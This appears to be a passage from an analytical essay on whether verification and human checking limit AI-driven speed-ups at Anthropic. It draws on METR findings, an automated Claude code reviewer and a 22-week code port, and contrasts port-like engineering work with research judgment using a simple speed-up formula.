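Mowshowitz takes METR's findings as a sign that progress will keep accelerating, and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says more narrowly that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Checking could still slow Anthropic down without preventing further acceleration.

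Others expect a lot more. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. For that to happen, Claude would also have to take over most of the checking, since people couldn't read the output of a research department that Claude runs.

There are signs that this has begun. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* reports that when Anthropic tested an automated Claude reviewer on past changes, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai outages. The checks in place at the time had missed these bugs.

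Catching a third of these bugs isn't enough to keep up with the growth in code, however. If Anthropic merges eight times as much code with the same number of such bugs per line, and the reviewer catches a third of them, more than five times as many will still get past it (8 × 2/3). To keep the number from rising, the reviewer would have to catch seven out of eight. Newer models may come closer to this, and the reviewer is only one of several checks.

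The port supports the case for automated checking in another way. In June, Claude drafted rules from the engineers' review comments, and after the engineers edited them, one rule led Claude to find seven more guesses in the code. One correction could then replace several, so engineers should have needed to make fewer corrections as the project went on. A monthly count of rejected fixes would show how fast that need fell, and would be much better evidence than one good example.

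Some waiting can't be automated, such as waiting for a customer's next weekly report to show whether a fix worked. AI companies face longer waits of this kind when they train a large model. An agent can shorten the wait by finding a smaller test that gives the same answer, but someone then has to confirm that the smaller test is reliable.

On balance, the port is better evidence that checking limits a project at a given moment than that checking will keep limiting AI companies for years. The 22 weeks included building the comparison system, keeping up with changes to the Python service and working out rules for the agents. A second, similar port could reuse much of that work and would probably go faster.

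### Why a port reveals little about research

All of this checking used the old Python service as the standard for correct output. Research has no such standard, because it aims to find out something nobody knows yet.

Suppose Anthropic's researchers want Claude to give better advice to the traveller who asks about an umbrella in Oslo. In the port, an agent could check in under a second whether two prompts were identical. Here, a researcher first has to decide what counts as better advice. Perhaps Claude should mention the wind, which makes umbrellas useless, or just answer yes or no. The researcher then has to change the training, run it, collect enough replies to tell an improvement from random variation, and make sure that Claude hasn't got worse at something else. If the result is disappointing, the idea may be bad or the code may contain a mistake, and the researcher has no earlier implementation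 of the idea to check the code against.

Research also involves choosing what to work on. In the port, the existing Python service already defined the work, except for decisions about what was fit to ship, such as the one about the web-search shortcut. Favaro and Clark report that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but someone else still has to specify it. In April 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", in a passage that Kwa quotes.

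However, a good deal of the work in an AI company does resemble a port. For example, engineers rewrite training code to run faster while producing the same numbers, or move it to a new kind of chip. Other tasks have results that a program can score. In April 2026, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to make more than 800 fixes for a persistent kind of API error, and the error rate showed whether they worked.

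The share of such work matters a great deal. If a share *k* of a research project resembles the port and runs 3.2 times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − *k* + *k*/3.2)

| Share of the project that resembles a port | Whole project faster by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2.2 |

The 3.2 still depends on the assumed year of human coding, and nobody has published a value for *k*. The formula also assumes that the mix of work in each project stays the same as before. Researchers who can get code easily will choose projects that need a lot of it, such as trying twenty variations of an idea instead of arguing about which one to try. Kwa's model includes this shift, which is one reason it gives a larger speed-up when it also starts with half the time spent on code.

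METR's estimate has the same limitation as the port, because much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic could be improving Claude twice as fast as before on tasks that a program can score, with a much smaller speedup on tasks that an expert has to judge.
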